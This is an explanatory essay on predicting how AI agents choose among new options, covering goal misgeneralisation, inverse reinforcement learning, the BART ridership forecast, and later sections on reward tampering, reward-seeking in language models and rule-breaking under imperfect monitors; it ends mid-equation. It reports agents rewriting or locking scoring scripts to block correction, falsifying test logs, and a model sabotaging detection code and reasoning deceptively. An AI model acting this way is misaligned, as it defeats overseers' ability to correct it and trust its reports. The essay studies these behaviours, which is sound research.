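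Forecasters need to know whether the network contains the causal model, because its choices about new options are more likely to follow the model if it uses one than if it has stored a list of answers. Causal abstraction is a method for testing this. Researchers pick a part of the network's activity that might represent a variable, such as blood pressure. They record that activity while the network processes one patient's data, then paste it in while the network processes another's. If they have picked the right part, the network should now treat the second patient as though they had the first patient's blood pressure. Researchers score the match between the network and the causal model by how often these swaps produce the output the model predicts.

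A network may spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers first apply a reversible transformation, called an alignment map, that describes the activity in new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates and then reverse the transformation. A computer adjusts the map until the swaps work as well as possible. Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network matches any algorithm for the task it performs. The proof mainly assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output. A flexible map can then identify the input from the activity and substitute whatever activity gives the answer the algorithm requires, so the researchers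 credit the network with a calculation that the map performs.

Sutter and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They had language models complete sentences. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model has to supply "Juana". The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones had learned the task. With a complicated enough map, the swaps worked almost perfectly even on untrained models with random weights. In the largest model, swaps using a linear map worked almost perfectly only after full training.

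Linear maps therefore seem more informative, but only if networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they sometimes don't. They also note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that a map fitted to some inputs will work on new ones. But in their experiments the maps did work on new inputs of the same kind, so passing that check doesn't show that a network contains the algorithm. Researchers looking for a causal model in the medical AI could fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. Only the amount by which the trained network outscores the copy would be evidence for the model.

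### Asking the AI what it believes

The hospital could instead train the AI to report its beliefs but, as the previous case described, training that judges only behaviour may produce an AI that reports what its evaluators would conclude. Friedl and colleagues proved this. They use causal influence diagrams to state the problem and, like Richens and Everitt, define an agent as a map from changes in the environment to policies. They call an agent robustly capable if its policy is optimal after every change. Where the 2024 theorem applies, testers can recover an accurate causal model from such an agent's choices. But the agent may still answer dishonestly, so testers who show that an AI has an accurate model can't conclude that it will report what the model implies.

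The diagram in their main example shows why feedback doesn't solve this. An AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. The developers can score an answer about temperature against the measurements. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers have no record of it, so they can't score an answer about sunshine against the truth. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

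Sunshine can still affect the utility through the measurements, so testers have another way to learn what the AI believes about it. They could hide the thermometer reading, tell the AI that the sun was shining, and see what temperature it reported. After enough tests, they could work out how the AI believes sunshine affects each measurement, and so how likely it should think sunshine is on a given day, without asking it. They would have to name the hidden variable and convince the AI that it had changed, so the method would not work for something that the AI had discovered but its testers had never thought of.

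## A maze agent and a new railway: predicting choices when the goal is uncertain

The hospital could infer its AI's causal beliefs only because it knew what the AI valued. A forecaster may instead know how the world works but not what the agent values. Even after she has watched it for a long time, several goals may still explain everything it has done.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately created agents like this by training neural networks to play simple video games. In one game, a mouse explores a maze and earns a reward for reaching some cheese. The mazes varied during training, but the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers later put it somewhere else, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They got a similar result in CoinRun, the platform game that Ward and colleagues later used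 to test for intention. During training, a coin worth 10 points was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent still dodged enemies and got past obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level, often without the coin.

This is called goal misgeneralisation. In new conditions, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Nothing was wrong with the reward. "Reach the coin" and "go right" both earned the full reward on every training level, so the rewards did not favour learning one goal over the other.

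Agents also confused the goal with things other than position. Langosco and colleagues trained another mouse to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a game that rewarded opening chests, an agent learned to play with few keys available. When keys were plentiful, it still collected every key it could find, although half were useless.

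More varied training helped, but the amount of variety needed differed between games. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. In the maze, the mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it.

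### One diagram for each goal

A forecaster who doesn't know the goal can draw a diagram for each candidate goal. Here the decision is the mouse's route, which determines where it ends up, and the mouse can see the cheese. The cheese's location has an arrow to the utility in the diagram for a mouse that wants cheese, but not in the one for a mouse that wants to reach the corner. Only the cheese-seeking diagram admits value of information for the location, or a response incentive on it. The location never varied in training, so the mouse's behavior there couldn't show whether it would respond to a change.

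Suppose the developers now put the cheese at the end of a left-hand passage, and the corner is at the end of a right-hand one. They also add a cart that carries the mouse past both, but three times in ten it breaks down before reaching either. Each goal is worth 1 if the mouse achieves it.

| Option | Expected utility if the goal is cheese | Expected utility if the goal is the corner |
|---|---|---|
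| Left passage | 1 | 0 |
| Right passage | 0 | 1 |
| Cart | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the forecaster can't say which goal is more likely, she can predict only that the agent will go left or right. This still rules out the cart, whereas the proxy-goal bound for the medical AI could never rule out a treatment. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the goal is the corner, she predicts right with probability 0.6, left with probability 0.4, and the cart with probability zero.

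She has to solve each diagram before applying the weights. If she averaged the utilities first, she would get 0.4 for left, 0.6 for right and 0.7 for the cart, and would predict the cart, which neither mouse would take. That average describes a mouse that values both things, whereas she thinks the mouse values one of them and is unsure which.

But a mouse could also value both. If it puts weight w on cheese and 1 − w on the corner, it takes the cart whenever w is between 0.3 and 0.7. In training, it would have behaved exactly like the other two. The forecaster can therefore rule out the cart only if she can rule out such mixed goals.

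Langosco and colleagues tested a rival explanation of the agent's behavior in CoinRun, that it was heading for the wall at the end of every training level. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The agent's critic nevertheless gave its highest estimates of future reward just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates. Although the actor learns from the critic's estimates, their goals differed in these new conditions, so no single utility node could represent both.

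### Where the weights come from

To set the weights, the forecaster can use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

If two goals predict the same behaviour throughout training, the training record doesn't change their relative probabilities. A test level can, but its result can mislead without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a retest of the game, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with the coin moved. This is weak evidence that it wanted the coin, because the coin is often on the way and a baseline agent collected it 55.50 per cent of the time. The retest suggested that the trained agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

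Suppose an agent that seeks the coin gets it in 95 per cent of levels, and one that just runs right gets it in 56 per cent. If both kinds of agent are equally likely at first, seeing the agent get the coin in one level raises the probability that it is a coin-seeker to only 63 per cent. Seeing it finish the level without the coin instead lowers the probability to 10 per cent, and the agent would then have to get the coin in about four more levels to bring the probability back to about even.

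The starting weights are harder to justify. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour goals that are simpler to learn or that provide more frequent feedback, but they acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. They can't get one from their experiments, because they designed the games to make the wrong goal easy to learn.

All of this assumes a frozen policy. If the developers retrain the mouse with the cheese in varied places, the reward will again favour going to the cheese, and the mouse's earlier goal will matter much less.

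### What behaviour can reveal about a reward

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described its basic difficulty in 2000. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy is optimal under it.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished harmless ambiguity about an agent's rewards from ambiguity that matters to a forecaster. Doubling every reward changes no choice in any environment, so a forecaster doesn't need to know whether the true rewards are the doubled ones. They call this representational unidentifiability. Uncertainty about whether a mouse wants the cheese or the corner is experimental unidentifiability, because the two mice would behave differently in some environment the observer hasn't seen.

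An observer who can put the agent in any environment needs only a few of them to remove the harmful kind of uncertainty about its goal. Amin and Singh prove that the number of environments needed to find the rewards of d states to within ε grows only in proportion to log(d/ε).

To see how so few can be enough, suppose the observer wants to know how much a mouse values each of 20 squares, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). She can build a maze in which a mouse starting on any square has to choose between that square and one other, and then stay there for good. She can find the best and worst squares in five mazes by running a knockout tournament. She then lets the mouse choose, at every square, between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best square or the worst. Each of these mazes halves the range in which each square's value can lie, so seven more mazes give all 20 values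 to within 0.01. The search for a switch point in the hospital used the same idea.

Few observers can choose environments so freely. For someone with a limited choice, Amin and Singh also give a method, which is to choose the environment that will shrink the set of possible rewards the most. But according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), most early research used data from one fixed environment, and even work that used several aimed to imitate the agent in those environments, not to predict what it would do in new tasks.

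### When an inferred reward transfers

Suppose a mouse at a junction always turns right, which takes it to a blue room. A reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its value. The mouse might get a reward of 1 for being in the blue room, or it might get 0.9 for turning right and nothing for the room. Turning right is worth 0.9 either way, so watching the mouse in this maze can't distinguish the two rewards. If a builder then swaps the passages, so that turning left leads to the blue room, a mouse with the first reward will turn left and a mouse with the second will still turn right.

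Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are possible for an agent that takes better actions more often, but not always. They assume that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value/λ), where λ measures how random the agent's choices are. If π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, the rewards that fit its behaviour are

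R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and v can be any function of the state. Changing v moves reward from one step of a route to another without changing what the agent does. At the junction, setting v to 1 for the blue room and 0 elsewhere turns the reward for turning right into the reward for reaching the room.

The last term depends on where each action leads, so two rewards that are equivalent in one maze may not be in another. Cao and colleagues prove that observing the agent in two environments with suitably different dynamics or discount factors is typically enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives similar conditions for two or three agents that share a reward but act under different dynamics.

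These results assume that each agent has adapted to its own environment. If the mouse wants to reach the blue room but its policy is frozen, it may turn right in the crossed maze out of habit. The observer would then wrongly conclude that the reward was for turning right.

She can also go wrong by misjudging how much the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose a mouse is indifferent between a small piece of cheese one step away and a large piece three steps away. With a discount factor of γ, the large piece is then worth 1/γ² times as much to the mouse as the small one. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that it is worth 1.23 times as much. If the true factor is 0.5, it is worth 4 times as much. Now someone adds a lever that delivers the large piece after one step, but works only half the time. The observer values the lever at 0.62 small pieces and predicts that the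 mouse will ignore it. The lever is actually worth 2 small pieces to the mouse, so the mouse pulls it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) measured how common such failures were in a toy problem with two observed agents. For each pair of discount factors an observer might assume, exactly one reward, up to a constant, reproduced the agents' behaviour. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks. An inferred reward can therefore fit every past choice and still give poor predictions of what the agent will do with new options.

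Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to determine exactly which wrong assumptions about an agent's behaviour each standard method can tolerate. They also cite earlier work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on observers who are wrong about which options the agent had. This error is especially serious when the agent is about to get new options. If the observer doesn't know that a closed door blocks the way to the cheese, she may infer that the mouse doesn't like cheese, and predict that it will ignore the cheese when someone opens the door.

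### A railway that nobody had ridden

Economists have had to predict how people will use a new option. In a well-known case from the early 1970s, San Francisco was about to open an electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, used choices commuters had made before it opened to forecast how many would take it to work. In 1975, when the trains were running, he interviewed the same people to check the forecast.

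Nobody had ever chosen BART, so its popularity could not be estimated directly. McFadden's model instead assigned values to attributes that the railway shared with existing forms of transport, such as travel time and cost. It gives each option i a score Vᵢ, which is a weighted sum of the option's attributes, and the probability that a commuter chooses it is

P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vₖ)

where the sum runs over all available options k. This is called a multinomial logit model, and it has the same form as the noisy agent of Cao and colleagues. As Heckman (2023), in *Conditional Logit Models*, explains, one can estimate the weights from existing goods and combine them with a new good's attributes to predict how often people will choose it.

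McFadden's colleague Kenneth Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel*, published a set of weights estimated from 771 commuters before BART opened. The table applies four of these weights to an imaginary commuter. The figures are for a round trip, and the fare is given as the minutes of work the commuter needs to pay it.

| Attribute | Weight | Bus | Railway |
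|---|---|---|---|
| Fare, in minutes of pay | −0.0284 | 10 | 15 |
| Minutes on board | −0.0259 | 80 | 50 |
| Minutes of walking | −0.0689 | 10 | 20 |
| Minutes between departures | −0.0318 | 20 | 10 |
| Score | | −3.68 | −3.42 |

The railway scores 0.26 higher than the bus, so the commuter is exp(0.26), or about 1.3, times as likely to choose it. If commuters like this one drove 80 per cent of the time and took the bus 20 per cent before the railway opened, the model predicts that they will now drive 63 per cent of the time, take the bus 16 per cent and take the railway 21 per cent.

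McFadden's Nobel lecture (2001, in *Decisiones económicas*) reported results for 631 commuters. The model predicted that 6.3 per cent would take BART to work, with a standard error of 2.5 points, and 6.2 per cent did. The official 1973 forecast of about 15 per cent came from a gravity model, which predicts travel between two areas from their sizes and the travel time between them. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, adds that the official forecast contained "a dollop of BART boosterism". BART also overestimated its total ridership, expecting 258,500 riders in 1975 and getting 131,400 (ACCESS Magazine, 2016).

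The 6.3 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Train's paper also reports a forecast that includes every way of getting to BART.

| Way of getting to work | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 |
| Sharing a car | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5 | 0.6 |
| BART, reached by bus or car | 4.8 | 6.1 |

Here the model predicts that 12.3 per cent will use BART, but only 6.8 per cent did. Train then removed the option of walking to BART, along with the four people who had chosen it, and recalculated the shares. The predicted share became 6.3 per cent and the actual share 6.2 per cent. McFadden's other shares also match this second calculation, so his famous result leaves out the option that the model got most wrong. Nobody could have known to leave it out before the railway opened. The full forecast was still closer than the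 official one, but by a much smaller margin.

When Train looked for the cause of the error, he found no significant evidence that people valued a minute of travelling, waiting or walking differently for BART than for the bus. But walking to BART had some unmeasured drawback that walking to the bus did not, and choices made before BART opened could not show how much people would dislike it. The calculated walking times to bus stops were also too short, because they came from a plan for 1980 that included bus lines that did not exist yet.

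McFadden admits that the forecast was partly luck, and that his team was "right for the wrong reasons" because it overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. By his figures, the model gave the 39 people who took BART an average probability of 29 per cent of doing so, compared with 5 per cent for everyone else. These probabilities are useful for planning a railway, but not for predicting what a particular commuter will do.

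### The red bus and the blue bus

For the imaginary commuter, the railway reduced car and bus trips by the same proportion, so driving remained four times as common as taking the bus. In a logit model, the ratio between the probabilities of two options never depends on what else is available, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Train's forecast relied on this property, which allowed him to add BART without re-estimating anything.

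In McFadden's standard example of how this goes wrong, a car and a red bus are equally attractive, so each gets half the commuters. The bus company then adds a blue bus, identical except for its colour. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* shows that the model now gives each option one third. But adding a blue bus shouldn't make anyone stop driving, so we would expect half the commuters to drive and a quarter to take each bus. If the company added enough colours, the model would predict that almost nobody drives.

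A nested logit model groups similar options. If the car and each bus have equal scores, the car's share after the blue bus arrives is

1 / (1 + 2^(1−σ))

where σ measures how similar the buses are. With σ at 0, this is the ordinary model's one third. It rises to 0.41 when σ is 0.5 and approaches one half as σ approaches 1. But if the old records contain only one bus, they can't reveal σ, so the modeller has to judge how similar the new option is to the old one.

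Train tried two models that grouped the forms of public transport. They overestimated the use of public transport by 35 and 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the original model, so most of the error had a cause other than the lack of grouping.

A mixture over goals can also solve the problem. Suppose half the commuters always prefer cars and the other half always prefer buses. The blue bus then takes a quarter of all commuters from the red bus and none from the car. Similarly, if the developers add a second, identical passage to the cheese, a forecaster who gives cheese a weight of 0.4 will still predict that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.4. A model of a single noisy mouse would predict a higher probability just because there are now two ways to get there.

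### Whether goals and beliefs stay fixed as the menu grows

All these forecasts assume that new options leave the agent's goal unchanged. McFadden describes this as a feature of standard economic theory, in which people's preferences don't depend on the available alternatives. The economist Amartya Sen gave two counterexamples in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one if there are two. Someone who would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea may decline if the acquaintance also offers cocaine.

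In both cases, an extra option reverses the choice between two old ones. A logit model can't represent this because it keeps the ratio of the old options' probabilities fixed, but a causal diagram can if the modeller adds the right variable. The guest cares whether an apple is left for anyone else, so the modeller adds this as a variable, with an arrow from the decision and an arrow to the utility. The offer of cocaine is evidence about the host, so the modeller draws an arrow from the host's character to the menu and an information link from the menu to the decision. The guest's goal then stays the same, but the extra apple changes the effects of the choice and the cocaine changes what the guest believes.

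A modeller who can add variables after seeing the choice can explain any choice this way. To forecast a choice, she has to know beforehand which features of the menu matter. The same problem arises with language models, because their choices can depend on how a menu is presented. McFadden notes that people's perceptions are also sensitive to context, especially when the options are unfamiliar. He now recommends asking people what they would do in carefully described hypothetical situations, which was not part of the BART forecast.

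A new option may also make an agent aware of possibilities it had never considered. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) proposed a theory of how preferences and beliefs should change when this happens. They assume that the agent's ranking of lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds, stays the same as its set of options grows. When the agent discovers a new possibility, it shifts probability to it from the old ones in proportion to what each had, so the old ones keep their relative probabilities. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, in which the probability of a ruled-out possibility is shared among the remaining ones in proportion to what each had.

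The forecaster in the maze example can apply this rule. She gave cheese a weight of 0.4 and the corner 0.6, then realised that the mouse might value both enough to take the cart. If she gives this new possibility 0.2, the others shrink to 0.32 and 0.48, so she predicts the left passage with probability 0.32, the right with 0.48 and the cart with 0.2. The rule keeps the ratio between the old goals at two to three, but doesn't determine how much weight the new one should get.

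Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to discoveries that also rule out something the agent had thought possible. Philosophers, including Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, have objected to the rule because becoming aware of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Suppose a forecaster watching CoinRun assigns probability one half each to the goals "reach the coin" and "go right", and then thinks of "go to the wall". If this is a new rival, the rule lowers both old probabilities equally, perhaps to a third each. If it is a version of "go right" that she had failed to distinguish, the coin goal keeps its probability of one half and the other two goals share the rest, as in the bus example. But she may also take the discovery as a sign that training can fail to instil the coin goal in many ways, and lower that goal's probability relative to both of the others.

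## A language model that can reach its own reward signal

In the maze, wanting the cheese and wanting the corner both explained the mouse's training record. Wanting the reward itself would explain it too, but a mouse with that goal would still go to the cheese, because it had no other way to get the reward. A language model that writes and runs code may be able to edit the program that scores it. The model can gain by doing this if the utility node in its diagram is the score, but not if the node is the finished task.

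In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analysed agents that do pursue the score. They distinguish the implemented reward function, the program that computes the score, from the intended one, which would score what the designers want. An agent tampers with its reward when it improperly influences the process that produces that reward.

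### A scoring script that the model can edit

Suppose a model produces a report in two steps. In the first, it can do something to the script that will score the report. In the second, it writes either a long report or a short one. The script currently, and mistakenly, gives 3 points for a long report and 1 for a short one. The developers want short reports, so they will swap the two scores between the steps.

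The model can leave the script alone, lock the file so that the correction fails, or rewrite the script to give every report 10 points. Locking or rewriting delays the report, and both the original script and the corrected one deduct half a point for the delay.

In the diagram, a directed path runs from the first action through the later script to the reward, so the graph admits a control incentive on the script. With these numbers, a model that maximises the reward it receives will rewrite the script and get 10 points. At step k, such an agent maximises

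Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where the sum runs over later times t, Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the script in force at time t.

Everitt and colleagues trace the remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could change any part of their own code. The agent scores its plans by the script in force when it makes them:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

This is called current-reward-function optimisation. The model can't affect Θₖ, because that script was already in place when it decided. A plan to rewrite the script therefore doesn't earn the 10 points.

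The model will still use the later script to choose the report's length, and its first step depends on whether it takes this into account. The table shows the value of each first step to three kinds of agent.

| First step | Reward received | Current script, foreseeing the later choice | Current script, ignoring the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the script alone | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Lock it | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
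| Rewrite it | 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

An agent of the second kind predicts that the corrected script will lead it to write a short report, which is worth only 1 point under the current script, so it locks the file. If it rewrote the script instead, it would later have no reason to prefer either length, so it would average 2 points, minus the half point for delay. An agent of the third kind plans as though it will keep using the current script, so it has no reason to interfere. The correction goes through, and the agent writes the short report that the developers want.

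Everitt and colleagues found the same three behaviours in a grid world where the intended task is to gather diamonds but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. The ordinary agent changes the function to reward both, then collects both. The second agent, which foresees the change to the function, avoids the user who would correct it and gathers rocks. The third, which ignores the change, lets the user correct the function and gathers diamonds. They suggest that Q-learning may naturally behave like the third agent and some versions of Sarsa like the second. This fits how Langlois and Everitt's learners treated the off switch.

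### What the remedy assumes

The agent that ignores changes has no incentive to influence its reward function if the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only states of the world, not what the function itself will later be. The first condition would fail if customers read the scoring script to decide whether to trust the model, since the model could then gain by editing the script to impress them. If both conditions hold and the function also carries no information about how the world will develop, the only incentive the agent that foresees changes can have is to preserve its reward function.

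Ignoring changes has drawbacks even when the conditions hold. If the model had time to prepare in the first step, it would gather material for a long report, even though it could have predicted that the developers were about to ask for a short one. It also has no incentive to protect the script from accidental damage.

An agent can plan for corrections without resisting them if its actions can't affect which reward function it ends up pursuing. One design scores plans by the script that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the example, that is the corrected script, so the model prepares a short report from the start. But it may ignore a real correction that the developers would not have made under the harmless policy.

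Another design treats what the developers want as an unknown fact and their feedback as evidence about it. Suppose the model thinks they are equally likely to want a long report or a short one, and that the right length is worth 3 points and the wrong one 1. Guessing earns 2 points on average, while asking first earns 2.5 after losing half a point for the delay, so the model asks. Its only incentive regarding feedback is to make it more informative. Everitt and colleagues warn that this incentive may still be harmful, since an agent could forcefully interrogate its users. The designers must also specify how feedback relates to what people want, because the agent never observes their wishes directly.

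### Fooling a script without editing it

A model can also leave the script intact and falsify the script's input. If the script counts passing tests in a log file, the model can write a false log. Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't prevent this, because the current script would give the false log full marks.

In a second grid world, an agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, which also supplies the input to its reward function. The agent has some reason to keep the camera's view accurate, because it needs the camera to find its way around. A language model that falsifies a log still has the true test results, so it lacks this reason to keep the log accurate.

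Everitt and colleagues consider a proposal by Bill Hibbard to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. A language model scored this way would gain nothing from a false log, because it wouldn't believe the log. The scorer would still have to read those beliefs correctly, and, as in the medical case, this is hard to check when nobody knows the truth. Everitt and colleagues also prove that if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that avoids the problem by rewarding only that policy. But anyone who could write such a function could usually write the policy itself.

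### Whether a trained model pursues reward

All of this assumes an agent that maximises reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, denied that reinforcement learning generally produces one. A simple policy-gradient method changes the network's parameters θ after each action by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | s)

where α is the learning rate and the last factor is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. The reward R determines how far the parameters move. The policy need not observe it, predict it or represent it at all. On this view, reward strengthens whatever computation produced the action, and that computation may be about the report, the reader or nothing in particular.

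Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably makes choices like taking the reward without the pizza over eating the pizza without the reward. The definition is about behaviour, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward. A model that passes its tests by hard-coding the answers may not meet it, because hard-coding earned reward in training and the model may keep doing it when no reward is on offer.

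The objection is strongest for tampering that a model has never tried. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of rewriting its script on each attempt, and training consists of 100,000 attempts. The chance that it rewrites the script at least once during training is about 10 per cent. Otherwise, the 10 points it could have earned have no effect on its parameters. A policy-gradient learner can be rewarded only for what it has done, unlike Everitt and colleagues' ordinary agent, which rewrites the script because it calculates what would happen if it did.

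The essay covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which don't plan with an explicit model of the world. But a network trained this way may itself learn to plan, so the learning rule alone doesn't determine what the network pursues. If the network learns to work out what will score well and then do it, it can apply that skill to an option that never came up in training.

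There is some evidence that training language models on one kind of cheating leads to others. Carson Denison and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained on milder cheating went on, very rarely, to rewrite their own reward code when they had access to it. The models they tested are now old.

In late 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests for unrelated kinds of misconduct. It reasoned deceptively in about half of its answers to questions about its goals. When asked to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it sabotaged the work 12 per cent of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour in conversations, but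 much of the misconduct in agentic tasks remained.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but the broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The model earned the same rewards for the same tricks, so the rewards alone can't explain the difference in what it learned. This supports Turner's claim that one can't infer a system's goal from its reward function, but not a forecast that such systems will be harmless.

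### Versions of o3 taught opposite beliefs

Cheating doesn't show that a model is thinking about reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking (earning a high reward through unintended actions) from reward-seeking (working out what would be rewarded and doing that). A program that learned to drive a boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking with no concept of reward. If a coding model could hard-code its answers but doesn't because a grader would probably notice, it is reward-seeking without reward-hacking, and it behaves as intended while the grader is checking.

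In the contrastive-beliefs experiment from the mouse case, Højmark and colleagues set out to detect reward-seeking even when the model behaves well. Each of the two copies of a model read about 9,200 documents on what its grader and a rival authority wanted. Most of the tests used matters of coding style with no right answer, for example whether to build a list with a loop or in a single expression called a comprehension. If R is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the gap is

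logit R(grader wants them, rival doesn't) − logit R(rival wants them, grader doesn't)

where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. They used log-odds because a share that is already close to 0 or 1 can't move much further.

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to rise during o3's training, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. Gaps between two authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively flat. The contrast was largest in the honesty test, where believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and not honesty, multiplied the odds that the model would break its promise by about 2 in an early version and about 68 in a late one.

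These figures need careful interpretation. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient to the model. A later version might also be better at using what it has read, which would widen any existing gap. The gaps between other authorities stayed flat, but this is only partly evidence against that explanation, because a model indifferent between users and OpenAI's leadership would show no gap however well it had absorbed the documents.

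An accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a similar result on a second honesty test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The researchers also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. That training raised the average gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It had much less effect on Kimi K2.5, which had learned to reward-hack less strongly, according to Redwood's assessment.

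In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not replicate the main finding. Reward-seeking may need more training than Olmo received, a more capable model, or something particular to o3's training. One failed replication isn't enough to determine which, but it does mean that a forecaster shouldn't assume reinforcement learning always has this effect.

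Evidence from models' internal activity supports the same conclusion as the o3 results. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it.

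None of these experiments shows whether the model would rewrite its scoring script. "What the grader rewards" could mean the approval of the current grader or whatever number the scoring process outputs. A model that pursues the current grader's approval resembles an agent that scores its plans by the current script. It may try to fool the grader but gains nothing by replacing it. When a late version of o3 was asked for an odd number, it noticed stray text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4. A model with either goal would give that answer. To tell the two goals apart, researchers would have to let the model change which answers the grader rewards and see whether it did.

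### Predicting the goal from what training selects

The o3 experiment measures a goal that training has already instilled. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) try to predict which goals training will instil. They argue that we should expect an AI to have motivations that make it act in ways that cause training to keep those motivations. In their causal graph of this process, actions in training affect the reward, the reward affects which patterns of thought gain influence over the AI's behaviour, and those patterns affect what happens once the AI is in use.

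A motivation does well in this graph if it aims at something that leads to selection or follows from it. An AI that wants reward will act in ways that get it selected. So will an AI that wants influence after training, because only a selected AI can have that influence. A collection of narrower drives that together earn high reward can do just as well. Three very different utility nodes therefore predict similar behaviour in training.

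One can put numbers on the idea for a common form of training that maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If each motivation m always earns the same reward r, the best policy gives it a weight of

P_after(m) ∝ P_before(m) × exp(r / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model acts from a wish to do the task 90 per cent of the time and from a wish for reward 10 per cent of the time. The grader has some flaws, so the first motivation earns 0.80 on average and the second, which exploits them, earns 0.95. With β at 0.05, the wish for reward ends up with 69 per cent of the weight. With β at 0.5, it has only 13 per cent. If the grader had no flaws and both motivations earned the same, the weights would stay at 90 and 10 per cent however long training went on.

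Fixing the known flaws in a grader therefore removes one source of pressure towards reward-seeking, but leaves whatever share of reward-seeking was there at the start. The starting weights matter a great deal, and they are as hard to find as the prior over the mouse's goals. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model omits an AI's reflection on its own motives, which could change those motives after selection.

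Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies a similar analysis to training with safety rules and an imperfect monitor. Suppose a mission is worth 10 points, and the agent succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it breaks a rule and 50 per cent if it keeps it. If the monitor catches a violation with probability q and the penalty is 20 points, breaking the rule pays when

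0.9 × 10 − 20q > 0.5 × 10

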